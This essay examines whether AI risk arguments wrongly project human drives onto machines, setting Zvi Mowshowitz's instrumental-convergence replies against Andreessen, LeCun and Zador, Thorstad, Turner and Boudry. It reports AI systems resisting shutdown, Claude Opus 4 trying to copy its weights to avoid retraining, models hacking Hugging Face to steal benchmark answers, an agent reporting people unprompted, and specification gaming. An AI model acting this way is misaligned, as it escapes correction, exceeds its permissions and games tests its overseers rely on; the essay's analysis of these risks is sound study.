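# Is AI risk anthropomorphism? Zvi Mowshowitz's replies to the projection objection

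## The claim that AI risk arguments project human drives onto machines

Arguments that advanced AI could destroy humanity depend on a prediction about what such machines would try to do. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of this outcome, make such a prediction in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They argue that AI will not stop at human ability, that a system far surpassing people is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way and very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous.

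Critics often reply that the steps about goals describe people rather than machines. People want power and fear death, and these critics consider it anthropomorphism to expect the same of a computer. Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, such as desires or feelings, to something that is not human. The projection objection is the claim that AI risk arguments make this mistake by assuming machines will have human drives.

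Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, rejects the objection. His main reply rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, are useful for many different final goals.

A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps achieve something else. For someone saving money to buy a house to raise children in, the money is an instrumental goal, and the house may be one too. A frightening action looks different depending on which kind of goal lies behind it. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes a scenario from "AI 2027", a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, an AI called Consensus-1 spends some months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories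 and solar panels, comes to find the remaining humans "too much of an impediment", and kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. The killing is instrumental because it removes an obstacle, but a sceptic can fairly ask what goal it serves and why a computer would want to cover the prairies at all.

Critics who make this objection mean different things by it. Some hold that a machine wants nothing because it is not alive (the no-goals version). Others accept that machines have goals but hold that they lack drives for dominance and survival, because evolution gave those drives to animals and has never acted on computers (the evolved-drives version). People often conflate the two, sometimes within a paragraph, but very different evidence would count against each.

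### The no-goals version

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued the no-goals version in June 2023. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", meaning that it ascribes to AI a property that things of its kind cannot have. Andreessen describes AI as mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He writes that it "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", because "it's not alive", and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

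Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Only living things, which evolution has shaped for the struggle to survive, want anything or have goals.
2. An AI system is a machine running code, and is not alive.
3. So an AI system has no wants and no goals.
4. A machine could decide to kill humanity only if it had some goal of its own.
5. So no AI system will decide to kill humanity, and to predict that one will is a category error.

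Andreessen's reasoning is valid, and hardly anyone would dispute that computers are not alive. But the argument also depends on the premise that only living things have goals, which he does little to support. He points out that evolution has primed animals, including humans, for the battle for survival. That would explain why animals are combative, but it doesn't show that a thing with no evolutionary history has no goals of any kind.

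Andreessen's argument also needs "goal" to mean the same thing throughout, and neither of two possible meanings makes all his premises true. If a goal is a felt wish, it is plausible that only living things have goals, but "no danger" doesn't follow from "no goals", since a machine whose actions reliably led to people's deaths would kill them whether or not it felt anything. If a goal is whatever outcome a system's actions steer towards, by different routes as circumstances change, the step from "no goals" to "no danger" is more plausible, but it is false that only living things have goals. A chess program has no feelings about the game and will still give up a bishop to force mate.

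A single machine would refute the no-goals version if it clearly steered towards an outcome, worked around obstacles on the way and found means that nobody specified. A defender could reply that such a machine still isn't alive and so doesn't *really* want anything. But then nothing a machine did could count against the claim, and the claim couldn't reassure anyone about what machines will do. Andreessen himself complains that believers in AI catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis and cannot name what would falsify their view. That demand is reasonable, and it applies to his own position as well.

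Andreessen also uses human terms when he describes AI's benefits. Earlier in the same essay, he promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate", and credits AI with the machine version of infinite love. Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of the essay, calls this a bait and switch, because Andreessen gives AI virtues on one page and treats it as only code a few pages later. The inconsistency doesn't show that machines have goals. Andreessen could reasonably say that "compassionate" is shorthand for how the tutor behaves, but then people who worry about AI can use "wants" the same way.

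The essay also insists that people own and control the technology, which is a separate argument. Andreessen returned to it that October in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", from which Fortune (2023) quotes the line that humans will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". This is a claim about who stays in charge, and it does not support the idea that machines lack goals. A farmer owns a bull and mostly controls it, and the bull still has goals. Whether AI wants anything hardly matters if human control is secure, but if it isn't, pointing out who owns the AI does not help much.

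Andreessen, an advocate of fast AI development, calls the development and proliferation of AI a moral obligation. That view suits effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that favours developing AI as fast as possible. People hostile to the AI companies also make the no-goals version of the objection. It came up again in July 2026, after a group of OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a benchmark. *A big week for AI denialism*, in the newsletter Platformer, describes the replies its columnist got after posting about related incidents on the social network Bluesky. Some of those who replied thought the whole affair was marketing. A user named Archer argued more carefully that the "category error" is to accept that there is intent in "the statistical generation of goal seeking behavior" and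 to describe it in anthropomorphic terms. Archer wrote, "The only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action."

Archer uses Andreessen's phrase but takes a weaker position, which I think is better. Archer grants that the system's behaviour is goal-seeking and denies only that there is any intent behind it besides the user's. Refuting that would require showing a machine pursuing something its instructions did not contain, not just overcoming obstacles.

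Archer's account leaves part of the Hugging Face break-in unexplained. The models were trying to score well on a test that people had set them, so their final goal plausibly came from outside. But on any natural reading, people didn't give them the instrumental goal of breaking into another company.

### The evolved-drives version

*Don't Fear the Terminator* appeared on Scientific American's blog network on 26 September 2019. Its authors were Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. They do not deny that machines can have goals. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills "in pursuit of a goal", and add that it supplies the means and never the goal itself. In animals the goals come from natural selection, which wired survival and reproduction into even simple nervous systems.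 AI has no such history, and so its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". Their argument comes to this:

1. Animals have drives for survival and dominance because natural selection favoured those drives.
2. Intelligence does not produce such drives by itself.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. So an AI system, however intelligent, will not seek to survive or dominate unless people give it that goal.
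5. So an accidental AI takeover is very unlikely.

LeCun and Zador also explain why so many people link intelligence with a drive to dominate. Humans descend from often violent primates among whom intelligence helped individuals gain rank, so we tend to conflate the two. They suggest that the link might not seem inevitable if we had evolved from orangutans or elephants. Orangutans are clever and largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence, and that even among humans the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

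This is decent evidence that intelligence can exist without a desire to dominate. It isn't evidence that intelligence can exist without a drive to survive, because every animal on the list tries to stay alive. The story about primates, like Andreessen's remarks about Prometheus and *Frankenstein*, explains why people might believe machines are dangerous, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

The weakest point in the argument is the move to its fourth step. LeCun and Zador write that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct". That is true, but a system can acquire a trait without evolving it. Refuting the evolved-drives version therefore requires showing how a machine could end up protecting itself or gathering power even though natural selection never shaped it and nobody asked it to. Two candidates are instrumental convergence and imitation of the human writing used to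 train AI models, and neither requires a machine to have anything like testosterone.

Platformer recalls that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, led in a test to believe that a hostile actor would retrain it, tried to steal and back up its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the evolved-drives version predicts that unevolved machines won't act to preserve themselves, this behaviour counts against it. If it claims only that they have no survival instinct, it could still be true, since copying the weights might have been a means to some other end. But then it no longer supports the reassuring conclusion about takeover that the article was written to defend.

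LeCun himself relied less on biology in the online debate that followed, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell was among his opponents. He argued that the danger would be real only in a fantasy world whose engineers were clever enough to build superintelligent machines yet stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". This argument assumes that the machines will have objectives and that people will be competent enough to choose them well. He also thought the discussion was premature. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) quotes him as saying that "we are arguing about the sex of angels" until someone has the beginnings of a design for autonomous systems with non-trivial intelligence. Whatever its merits in 2019, that objection no longer applies, since the models that broke into Hugging Face had been running unattended for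 days.

Pinker belongs mostly in this camp. In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he made the evolved-drives version of the objection, mocking the notion that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". A year later, in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that discussions of the threat were "unmoored from evolutionary biology", among other fields.

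Not everything Pinker says against AI risk is a projection objection. In September 2026, after the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate, Pinker replied with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). In it he stands by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips consumes everything, including human bodies, as raw material. It is hard to call this scenario a projection of human drives, though it may well be preposterous, since no human has ever wanted paperclips like that. The letter's first argument, as Alexander quotes it in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), is not about projection either. Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated upwards to omniscience, and that any intelligent system is good at some problems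 and bad at others. If he is right, the mistake is the claim that AI will far surpass people, and questions about its motives hardly arise.

### Why the difference matters

If a company told an AI system to keep a factory running, Andreessen would say that the system has no goals and that only the staff do. LeCun and Zador would say that it has exactly the goal the company gave it, and that it will not mind being switched off. The system might then reroute deliveries, find new suppliers and get round a broken machine in a way no engineer had thought of. This resourcefulness would count against Andreessen's view but not against LeCun and Zador's, because they predicted a machine that serves the goals we set for it. It would count against their view if the system took steps to prevent its own shutdown.

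The no-goals version denies Bensinger and colleagues' claim that a very capable AI would be goal-oriented. Someone who holds the evolved-drives version can accept that claim but has to dispute a later step in their argument, by arguing that people will give machines the right goals or that a machine with the wrong ones would still have no reason to seek power. A critic can't comfortably do both, because saying that an AI will only ever pursue the goals we set for it already grants that it pursues goals.

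## Mowshowitz's main reply: useful means, not human drives

Mowshowitz's main reply rests on the instrumental convergence argument, which is older than his blog. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro published a version in 2008 in "The Basic AI Drives", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in 2012. The word "drives" in Omohundro's title can mislead readers, because the argument does not depend on AI having drives in the human sense.

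Mowshowitz makes the reply piecemeal, in long posts from 2023, often while commenting on somebody else's story. Put together, it runs like this.

1. People build AI systems to achieve goals, and will go on doing so as the systems become more capable.
2. Staying in operation, having resources and being free of interference help with most goals.
3. A capable enough system finds whatever helps with its goal, and uses it unless something else it values outweighs the gain.
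4. So a capable system may resist shutdown or seek power without any urge to do either.

Power-seeking here means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. A firm that builds up cash before deciding what to buy is doing this on a small scale.

The claim that a capable system finds whatever helps is about optimization, which means searching among possible actions or designs for those that score best on some measure. A route planner asked for the fastest way across a county may send a lorry down a village street at night. This requires no hostility to the village. The planner's measure includes travel time but not the villagers' sleep, so a route that saves a minute scores higher even if it wakes everyone. Instrumental convergence applies the same reasoning to avoiding shutdown and acquiring money.

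How a system chooses therefore matters as much as the options available to it. The essay *No Instrumental Convergence Without AI Psychology* makes this point against people who think the danger lies in the space of possible plans itself, regardless of which system searches it. The essay uses "AI psychology" to mean anything that affects how a system computes its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and search methods.

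### Fetching coffee

Stuart Russell, one of LeCun's opponents in the 2019 debate, likes to say that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The figures that follow illustrate that remark and don't come from Mowshowitz.

Suppose a machine's only measure of success is whether a cup of coffee reaches a desk. It succeeds 95% of the time if nobody switches it off, but there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is therefore 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95) if it leaves the switch alone, and 95% if it disables the switch. A machine that picks the highest-scoring action will disable the switch.

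That calculation doesn't include a fear of death, and it hardly depends on the task being coffee. The figures could be the same for a machine that sorted post or filed tax returns, which is why people speak of convergence. The same reasoning applies to resources. If a spare machine would raise the 95% to 99%, the first machine has a reason to get one.

The machine may also value things other than delivering the coffee. If a delivered coffee is worth 1 and disabling the switch lowers the machine's score by more than 0.095, it does better to leave the switch alone. The reduction might come from a penalty the designers wrote in, the time it takes to disable the switch, or the weight the machine gives to people's instructions. A machine that settles for any plan with at least an 80% chance of success would also leave the switch alone, since it has an 85.5% chance without disabling it. So we can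 tell from the convergence argument what a machine will tend to do if nothing counts against it. To predict what a particular machine will do, we also need to know what else it values and how hard it searches.

The result also depends on the machine's skill. Suppose that an attempt to disable the switch can fail, and that people who catch the machine trying will certainly turn it off. If the attempt works with probability *r*, the chance of coffee is 0.95*r*, which is higher than the 85.5% from leaving the switch alone only when *r* is above 0.9. A less skilled machine will therefore leave the switch alone while a more skilled one with the same goal disables it. For machines like these, obedience in a weak one is poor evidence that a stronger one would obey.

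Designers could try giving the machine a credit, *v*, for being switched off, so that it had nothing to lose. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.855 + 0.1*v*, and disabling it is worth 0.95. The two are equal when *v* is 0.95. If *v* is lower, the machine has some reason to disable the switch. If *v* is higher, a switch-off scores better than trying to fetch the coffee, so the machine has a reason to provoke one. If no other penalties apply, only one value of *v* removes both incentives, and that value changes with the odds of success.

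Researchers use "corrigibility" to mean a system's readiness to accept correction and shutdown. In *The Crux List* (2023), a list of questions that could change someone's estimate of the danger from AI, Mowshowitz includes "Corrigibility, which is anti-natural" among the possible obstacles to making AI safe. He leaves open how big an obstacle it is. The coffee machine example suggests why someone might call corrigibility anti-natural. A simple goal gives the machine a reason to avoid interruption, and designers have to add the willingness to stop.

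### Why it doesn't matter whether the machine is alive

Andreessen would answer that the machine is not alive and so wants nothing. In *AI #15*, a June 2023 issue of his weekly round-up, Mowshowitz says he wrote detailed responses to two posts, evidently Andreessen's and one by the economist Tyler Cowen, but decided that they missed the point and deleted them. He kept only his judgment that Andreessen's arguments are "remarkably and puzzlingly poor given the author" and a promise to explain later why such people were making them. He doesn't address the claim that only living things have goals.

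He has little occasion to do so in the round-up's section on people who are not worried about AI, because apart from Andreessen, they mostly make other complaints. The writer Mike Solana thought that nearly everyone who claimed to be worried was lying to seem important, and Noah Giansiracusa attributed the alarm to effective altruists looking for a cause after a scandal.

Mowshowitz's discussion of a story about a drone is a better guide to how he would answer Andreessen. Vice had reported, falsely, that the US Air Force ran a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for killing its target, while a human operator could forbid a strike. In the story, the drone killed the operator, who was keeping it from earning points. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief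 of AI test and operations, had presented the test as real, then said that he misspoke and was describing a thought experiment. Mowshowitz, who had held off covering the story because it was too perfect an illustration, found it hard to call this anything but lying.

He still thought the behaviour was possible. He wrote that if the operator could only veto strikes, it would be "totally within established expectations" for a drone to eliminate the veto, provided that the scoring rewarded this, the simulation allowed it and the AI had some way to discover the option.

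Those conditions do not include life, consciousness or ambition. Whether the drone gains anything by killing its operator depends on the operator's exact role. If the drone cannot fire without the operator's approval, killing the operator gains it nothing, because approval will never come. If it may fire unless the operator objects, the operator can only reduce its score. This change in the rules turns the operator from something the drone needs into an obstacle, without making the drone any more alive.

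An online critic called SHL0MS objected that the outcome was plausible only if the drone's aim was to kill the target rather than find it, and that this aim made no sense when a human decides whether to fire. Mowshowitz replied that designers might well want to reward the kill, since a drone rewarded only for finding targets could find them too late to hit. That seems right, but SHL0MS had noticed that the danger comes from a particular choice of reward and kind of human control, and that people could choose differently.

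Since no drone did any of this, the story is not evidence that machines behave this way. Mowshowitz points instead to researcher Victoria Krakovna's collection of specification gaming cases, in which a system scores well on its assigned measure by doing something its designers never intended. In a well-known example, an AI trained on a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting bonus targets instead of finishing the race. Such cases are good evidence that optimized systems use means their designers don't want. They are weaker evidence that these systems seek power, because the boat-racing AI wasn't trying to stop anyone from switching it off.

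They also show that a system can develop a harmful habit without planning. During training, it can stumble on an action that scores well, and the training then makes that action more likely. A more capable system might work out that an operator stands in its way without any such trial and error. Mowshowitz's phrase about a path to discovering the option covers both cases. The coffee machine example and most arguments about superintelligence concern the more capable kind of system.

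Here "want" is shorthand for behaviour, as when a driver says that the satnav wants to take the motorway, and it implies very little else. Anyone who goes from "it wants the coffee delivered" to "it will be furious if we stop it" is projecting human feelings onto the machine, and the objection would be fair.

Some of the most pessimistic writers on AI also distinguish useful means from human drives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reject anthropomorphic arguments even when those arguments favour their own side. Their example, in the book's online supplement *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, is the idea that AIs will take offence at working hard without pay and turn on humanity in revenge. On the convergence argument, an AI might turn on humanity without resentment if people were preventing it from achieving its goal.

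### Where the goals come from

All this assumes that AI systems will have goals in the behavioural sense, which Mowshowitz treats as open to dispute in *The Crux List*. He asks whether intelligence requires having goals and preferences and planning ways to achieve them, both in general and in systems built like today's language models. He also asks whether having to reason about people with goals, in order to predict what they will write, gives a model the ability to pursue goals itself.

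His argument doesn't depend on a yes to any of these questions, because people can add whatever the technology lacks. He asks how much usefulness developers would give up by preventing an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as a person in all areas) from functioning as an agent, meaning a system that plans and acts towards a goal. He then asks how easy it would be to turn that AGI into an agent anyway, and whether it is plausible that people would not do so "at the first opportunity, given our past experiences". He leaves this as a question, but he almost certainly thinks they would.

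He was right about that: companies now sell AI agents as products.

Safety training can also give a model goals. In *AI #15* Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Nora Belrose, who worried that training a model to be harmless sets it against any user who wants to do harm. Such a user may plan over a long period, so the model has to plan too in order to win. Mowshowitz agrees that a system both harmless and useful must decide what counts as harm and steer towards harmless outcomes. "Sounds like an agent?" he asks. He also relays a report from Dan Neidle, who had told an AI agent to look for people marketing tax avoidance schemes. According to Neidle, the agent tried, without being told to, to send the list to the authorities, and failed only because it tried to use a Twitter interface that had been closed. Mowshowitz rightly qualifies the report with "if accurate".

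LeCun and Zador found it reassuring that people choose an AI's goals. The convergence argument starts from the same fact and reaches the opposite conclusion. A machine asked only to make coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't make coffee once it is switched off.

Mowshowitz gives much less argument for the claim that staying in operation and having resources help with *most* goals. His remarks on the drone show this for one scoring rule. In *The Crux List*, he asks how far an AGI seeking money and power on the internet could get by selling services, trading, starting businesses, hacking or blackmail, and who would stop it. These questions are about what the AGI could do, and he largely takes for granted that it would want money and power. The claim about most goals is the part of the argument that most needs support. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*,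 the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) contends that none of the leading defences establishes this claim in a form strong enough to support the conclusion about AI and human disempowerment.

Mowshowitz has another argument for expecting machines to protect themselves, which doesn't depend on the claim about most goals. In *AI #15* he discusses an article in Time by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that competition among AIs will act like natural selection, tending to favour selfish behaviour and to ingrain self-preservation. Mowshowitz's simpler version is that if something fitter than you enters the system, "beware if you are less fit". On this argument, a machine can protect itself without having worked out that survival serves its goals, because machines that happen to avoid shutdown are the ones that stay around for people to copy.

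LeCun and Zador say that AI never went through natural selection. Hendrycks replies that it is about to, which challenges them in a way the coffee machine example does not. But selection favours whatever gets copied, and so far people do most of the copying. If they keep the obedient systems and delete the rest, selection will favour obedience. Much depends on how long people control that choice, and in *The Crux List* Mowshowitz asks whether competition will reward those who give up control.

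### Accelerationists who don't make the objection

Mowshowitz's best-known quarrel with e/acc is about whether a future without humans would be bad, and has little to do with projection. In December 2023, after Forbes revealed the identity of the movement's founder, who wrote as "Beff Jezos", Mowshowitz published *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*. In it he condemns the magazine, then attacks the founder's views. He agrees with Yudkowsky that the two sides don't seem to disagree about which actions lead to which outcomes. He also says that only a small minority of people who use the e/acc label, perhaps 15%, hold the founder's position.

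Several readers thought Mowshowitz had misunderstood Jezos. One quoted the e/acc manifesto, which expresses no special loyalty to biological life and predicts that higher intelligences will be "naturally statistically favored" because they are better at finding and using resources. Another said that Jezos expects markets to keep AI from exterminating people, since that would destroy value. Neither defence is a projection objection and, if anything, the manifesto assumes that machines will gather resources and presents this as welcome.

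Another comment under the post deals more directly with the goals of AI systems. Someone had suggested that systems with final goals might lose out to systems with only instrumental ones. A reader replied that what makes AI potentially dangerous is "functionally pursuing unaligned goals, competently", and that it doesn't matter much to us whether those goals are final. That is surely correct for the people such a system would harm.

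Mowshowitz is less sure of catastrophe than his tone sometimes suggests. According to Asterisk's critical review *More Was Possible*, he recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book to general readers while being much less certain of its main premise. Someone can consistently accept that a capable system may seek power and doubt that it would succeed. In *The Crux List*, he asks when people would notice that an AGI was out of control, whether major governments would support shutting it down, and how long anyone would be willing to turn off the internet to do it.

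## The objectors' answers to instrumental convergence

The coffee machine disables its switch without any fear of death, so critics of the prediction need a stronger objection than that computers aren't animals. The more careful critics accept that staying in operation can be useful to a machine. Some say this isn't enough to support the prediction. Others say the reasoning still depends on assuming a humanlike mind, or that developers will remove any tendency to resist shutdown.

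### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical defence of the claim that *most* goals favour staying switched on.

Suppose a machine can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different scores to these four outcomes. In six of them, being switched off gets the top score. In the other 18, the top score goes to an outcome the machine can reach only by staying on. So if the machine's preferences are random, its favourite outcome requires staying on three times in four. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of three, this would be true 99 times in 100.

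The size of the scores doesn't affect this count. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean roughly that, if you reassign any goal's scores among the outcomes in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting versions favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller. Their theorems concern Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards usually counting for less.

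"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as, roughly, the average score an agent could get from there by acting optimally, taken across the goals it might have. If every outcome's score is a random number between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely, a machine that is off scores 50 on average, while a machine that can pick the best of three outcomes scores 75. Staying on therefore gives the machine more power in this sense, and the calculation doesn't assume that it wants power.

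These theorems assume that the machine always finds the best course of action. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped that assumption a year later in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their result requires only that the decision-maker be retargetable, roughly meaning that changing its goal can redirect its choices. A machine that settles for a good enough result can meet this condition.

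But training does not draw preferences at random. Developers reward some behaviour and discourage the rest, so they can aim for the one outcome in four that they want. If they successfully trained 95 systems out of 100 to prefer "stop when told", at most five would have a reason to resist, however many outcomes staying on led to. So anyone who uses the theorems to predict how real systems will behave has to argue that when training fails, it tends to produce systems that prefer staying on.

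### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to conflate. The weakest is that some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. The argument for catastrophe requires the strongest claim, that these agents would pursue them so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded.

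Thorstad argues that something can be useful for one of an agent's goals and still not be worth the harm it does to the others. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to keep receiving his salary. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Even among people who would rob a bank, very few want to rule the world.

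Defenders usually fill this gap by arguing that AI systems will have the wrong goals. In one experiment, an AI rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, a system trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen, but he points out that many of the examples involve very simple systems and that none shows an error nearly as large as the argument needs. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea also has the wrong goals, but that gives us little reason to worry.

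He also thinks that language models understand instructions too well to make the crudest mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what an agent would do, because stating the right action in conversation is easy. The models that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why people shouldn't steal test answers.

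Thorstad's objections to the theorems are harder to answer. He imagines designers replacing the single "off" outcome in the count above with ten harmless ones, in which the machine counts sheep in different ways in Dreamland, a sealed world it can never leave. Ten of the 13 outcomes now require the machine to give up control, so by the same reasoning it does so about 77% of the time. If this works, the danger has an easy fix. If it doesn't, because a clever machine would treat the ten ways of counting sheep as much the same, then the number of outcomes a choice can lead to was never a good guide to what the machine would choose.

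Thorstad adds that shuffled scores describe other possible machines, not the one we have. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more swaps that would make him do harm, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous.

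Even a machine that avoids shutdown would not necessarily disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would go on to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that superintelligent agents may prefer to keep their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering humans could close options, because it would leave fewer agents to deal with.

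The Dreamland objection weakens the counting argument but not the coffee machine example, which involves one particular goal and doesn't depend on a count. But defenders of instrumental convergence can no longer easily generalize from that example to other machines.

Thorstad may also be asking for more than the argument for catastrophe needs. He quotes a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which only *some* misaligned systems seek power over humans. One sufficiently capable system among thousands could cause a catastrophe. Thorstad could reply that anyone who gives up the general thesis then has to explain which systems will be dangerous and why. That demand seems fair. But even if he is right about the leading defences, it doesn't follow that capable machines will be safe.

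Other philosophers dispute only one of the proposed instrumental goals, goal preservation. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. The difficulty with this argument is that just before the change, the agent still has the goal and can still prevent the change, which looks like a threat to the goal.

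*Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) goes further than any of them. Arepo, who writes under that name on LessWrong and disclaims expertise, considers the definition murky, perhaps too murky to have produced any real prediction, and suspects that nobody can repair it. Even on the most charitable reading, Arepo finds the concept a poor guide to how AI systems behave. Arepo groups it with other sweeping predictions that people made before they had evidence, few of which came true.

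"Incoherent" seems too strong, since each of Thorstad's three claims is clear enough to be true or false, and the coffee machine is an instance of the first. Arepo is more persuasive in complaining that predictions of AI takeover depend heavily on a short informal argument, because people can defend the weak claim when challenged and otherwise rely on the strong one.

Arepo includes commentary on the Hugging Face attack among the misuses of instrumental convergence. Mowshowitz, by contrast, lists instrumental convergence among the findings in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) and calls the events "exactly what has been predicted". An attack of this kind supports Thorstad's second claim better than his third. It is evidence that real systems sometimes pursue useful means at other people's expense, but much weaker evidence about whether they would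 pursue them to the point of disempowering humanity.

### Whether human psychology comes back in

The engineer Eric Drexler raises a subtler version of the charge of anthropomorphism. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he points out that models of rational agents are themselves idealizations of human actors. They leave out a person's moods and mistakes but keep an individual who lasts through time and acts on stable preferences. Someone who predicts AI behaviour with such a model may therefore still be modelling the AI on a person, even without attributing human aggression to it.

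A model's origin doesn't determine where it applies. James Watt based horsepower on horses, but it also describes diesel engines. Drexler's point is still a good reason to check how well the model fits each case. The coffee machine fits because its inventor made it that way. A language model that answers one question and stops fits badly, while an agent that works for days towards a benchmark score fits rather better.

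Drexler's alternative is AI services that carry out bounded tasks. In *The Crux List*, Mowshowitz suggests that people would turn a passive AGI into an agent as soon as they could. This gives a commercial reason to expect systems that match the agent model, without challenging Drexler's account of where that model came from.

Turner, whose theorems defenders of convergence often cite, discusses a thought experiment in his essay on AI psychology, mentioned earlier. He quotes it from Rob Bensinger, who co-wrote *The Problem*. Someone picks a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with length affecting the odds, knowing only that it would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as a fast-running emulation of a human brain. Bensinger expects that carrying out the plan would almost certainly kill everyone, and he writes that the danger is "in the task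 itself".

If that is right, the projection objection doesn't apply, because a list of plans has no mind onto which anyone could project human drives. Turner answers that drawing plans at random is already a way of choosing them, and that a real AI will choose differently. An AI that dislikes lying will choose different plans from one that hates people.

Suppose the best dangerous plan for a project has a 90% chance of success and the best safe plan has an 80% chance. Those figures depend on the world, not on the AI. Turner calls the gap between them the alignment tax, meaning how much insisting on safety lowers the chance of success. An AI that cares only about success would pick the dangerous plan, while one that rules out dangerous plans would accept the ten-point loss. The danger would come from the task if the project had no safe plan, and entirely from the AI if the safe plan were just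 as good.

Turner also notices that Bensinger has switched to a different claim. Instrumental convergence holds that most *goals* favour similar actions, while Bensinger claims that most successful *plans* are dangerous, and either claim could be true while the other was false.

Bensinger's claim may still be a reasonable first guess. A reader of the essay compared it to closing a hatch between two containers of gas. In principle, somebody could build a device that tracked every particle and let particles through in only one direction. Without one, we correctly predict that the gas will stay spread out, because nearly all arrangements of the particles are spread out. In this analogy, safety training is an attempt to build the device, and the dispute is about how well it works.

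None of this assumes that the AI has a *human* psychology. Turner uses "psychology" so broadly that even a chess program has one. By his argument, people who predict disaster must say how the AI will select its plans, but they can do that without attributing pride or fear to it. Mowshowitz did this when he set out his conditions for the drone's behaviour, so his position is closer to Turner's than to Bensinger's.

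### Breeding for docility

The philosopher Maarten Boudry bases an objection on the fact that people still decide which AI systems get copied. In a paper answering Hendrycks, he and Simon Friedrich compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders decide which animals reproduce and favour friendly and obedient ones. Boudry extends the case to instrumental convergence in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, published by Human Progress. HAL, the spaceship computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills members of its crew after learning that they mean to disconnect it.

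Boudry argues that the word "goal" invites projection, because an animal keeps its evolved goals wherever it goes, while a chess program's goal covers only one game, or even one move. He notes that no chess engine resists being unplugged when it is about to checkmate its opponent. But a chess engine can only make chess moves, and no chess move can prevent someone from unplugging it. Its compliance is therefore little evidence of how a system that can send emails and run code would behave.

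His practical proposal is better. He would have designers make every goal conditional, so that the machine pursues it only while running and always subject to new instructions. They might also add a clause that cuts the machine's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way.

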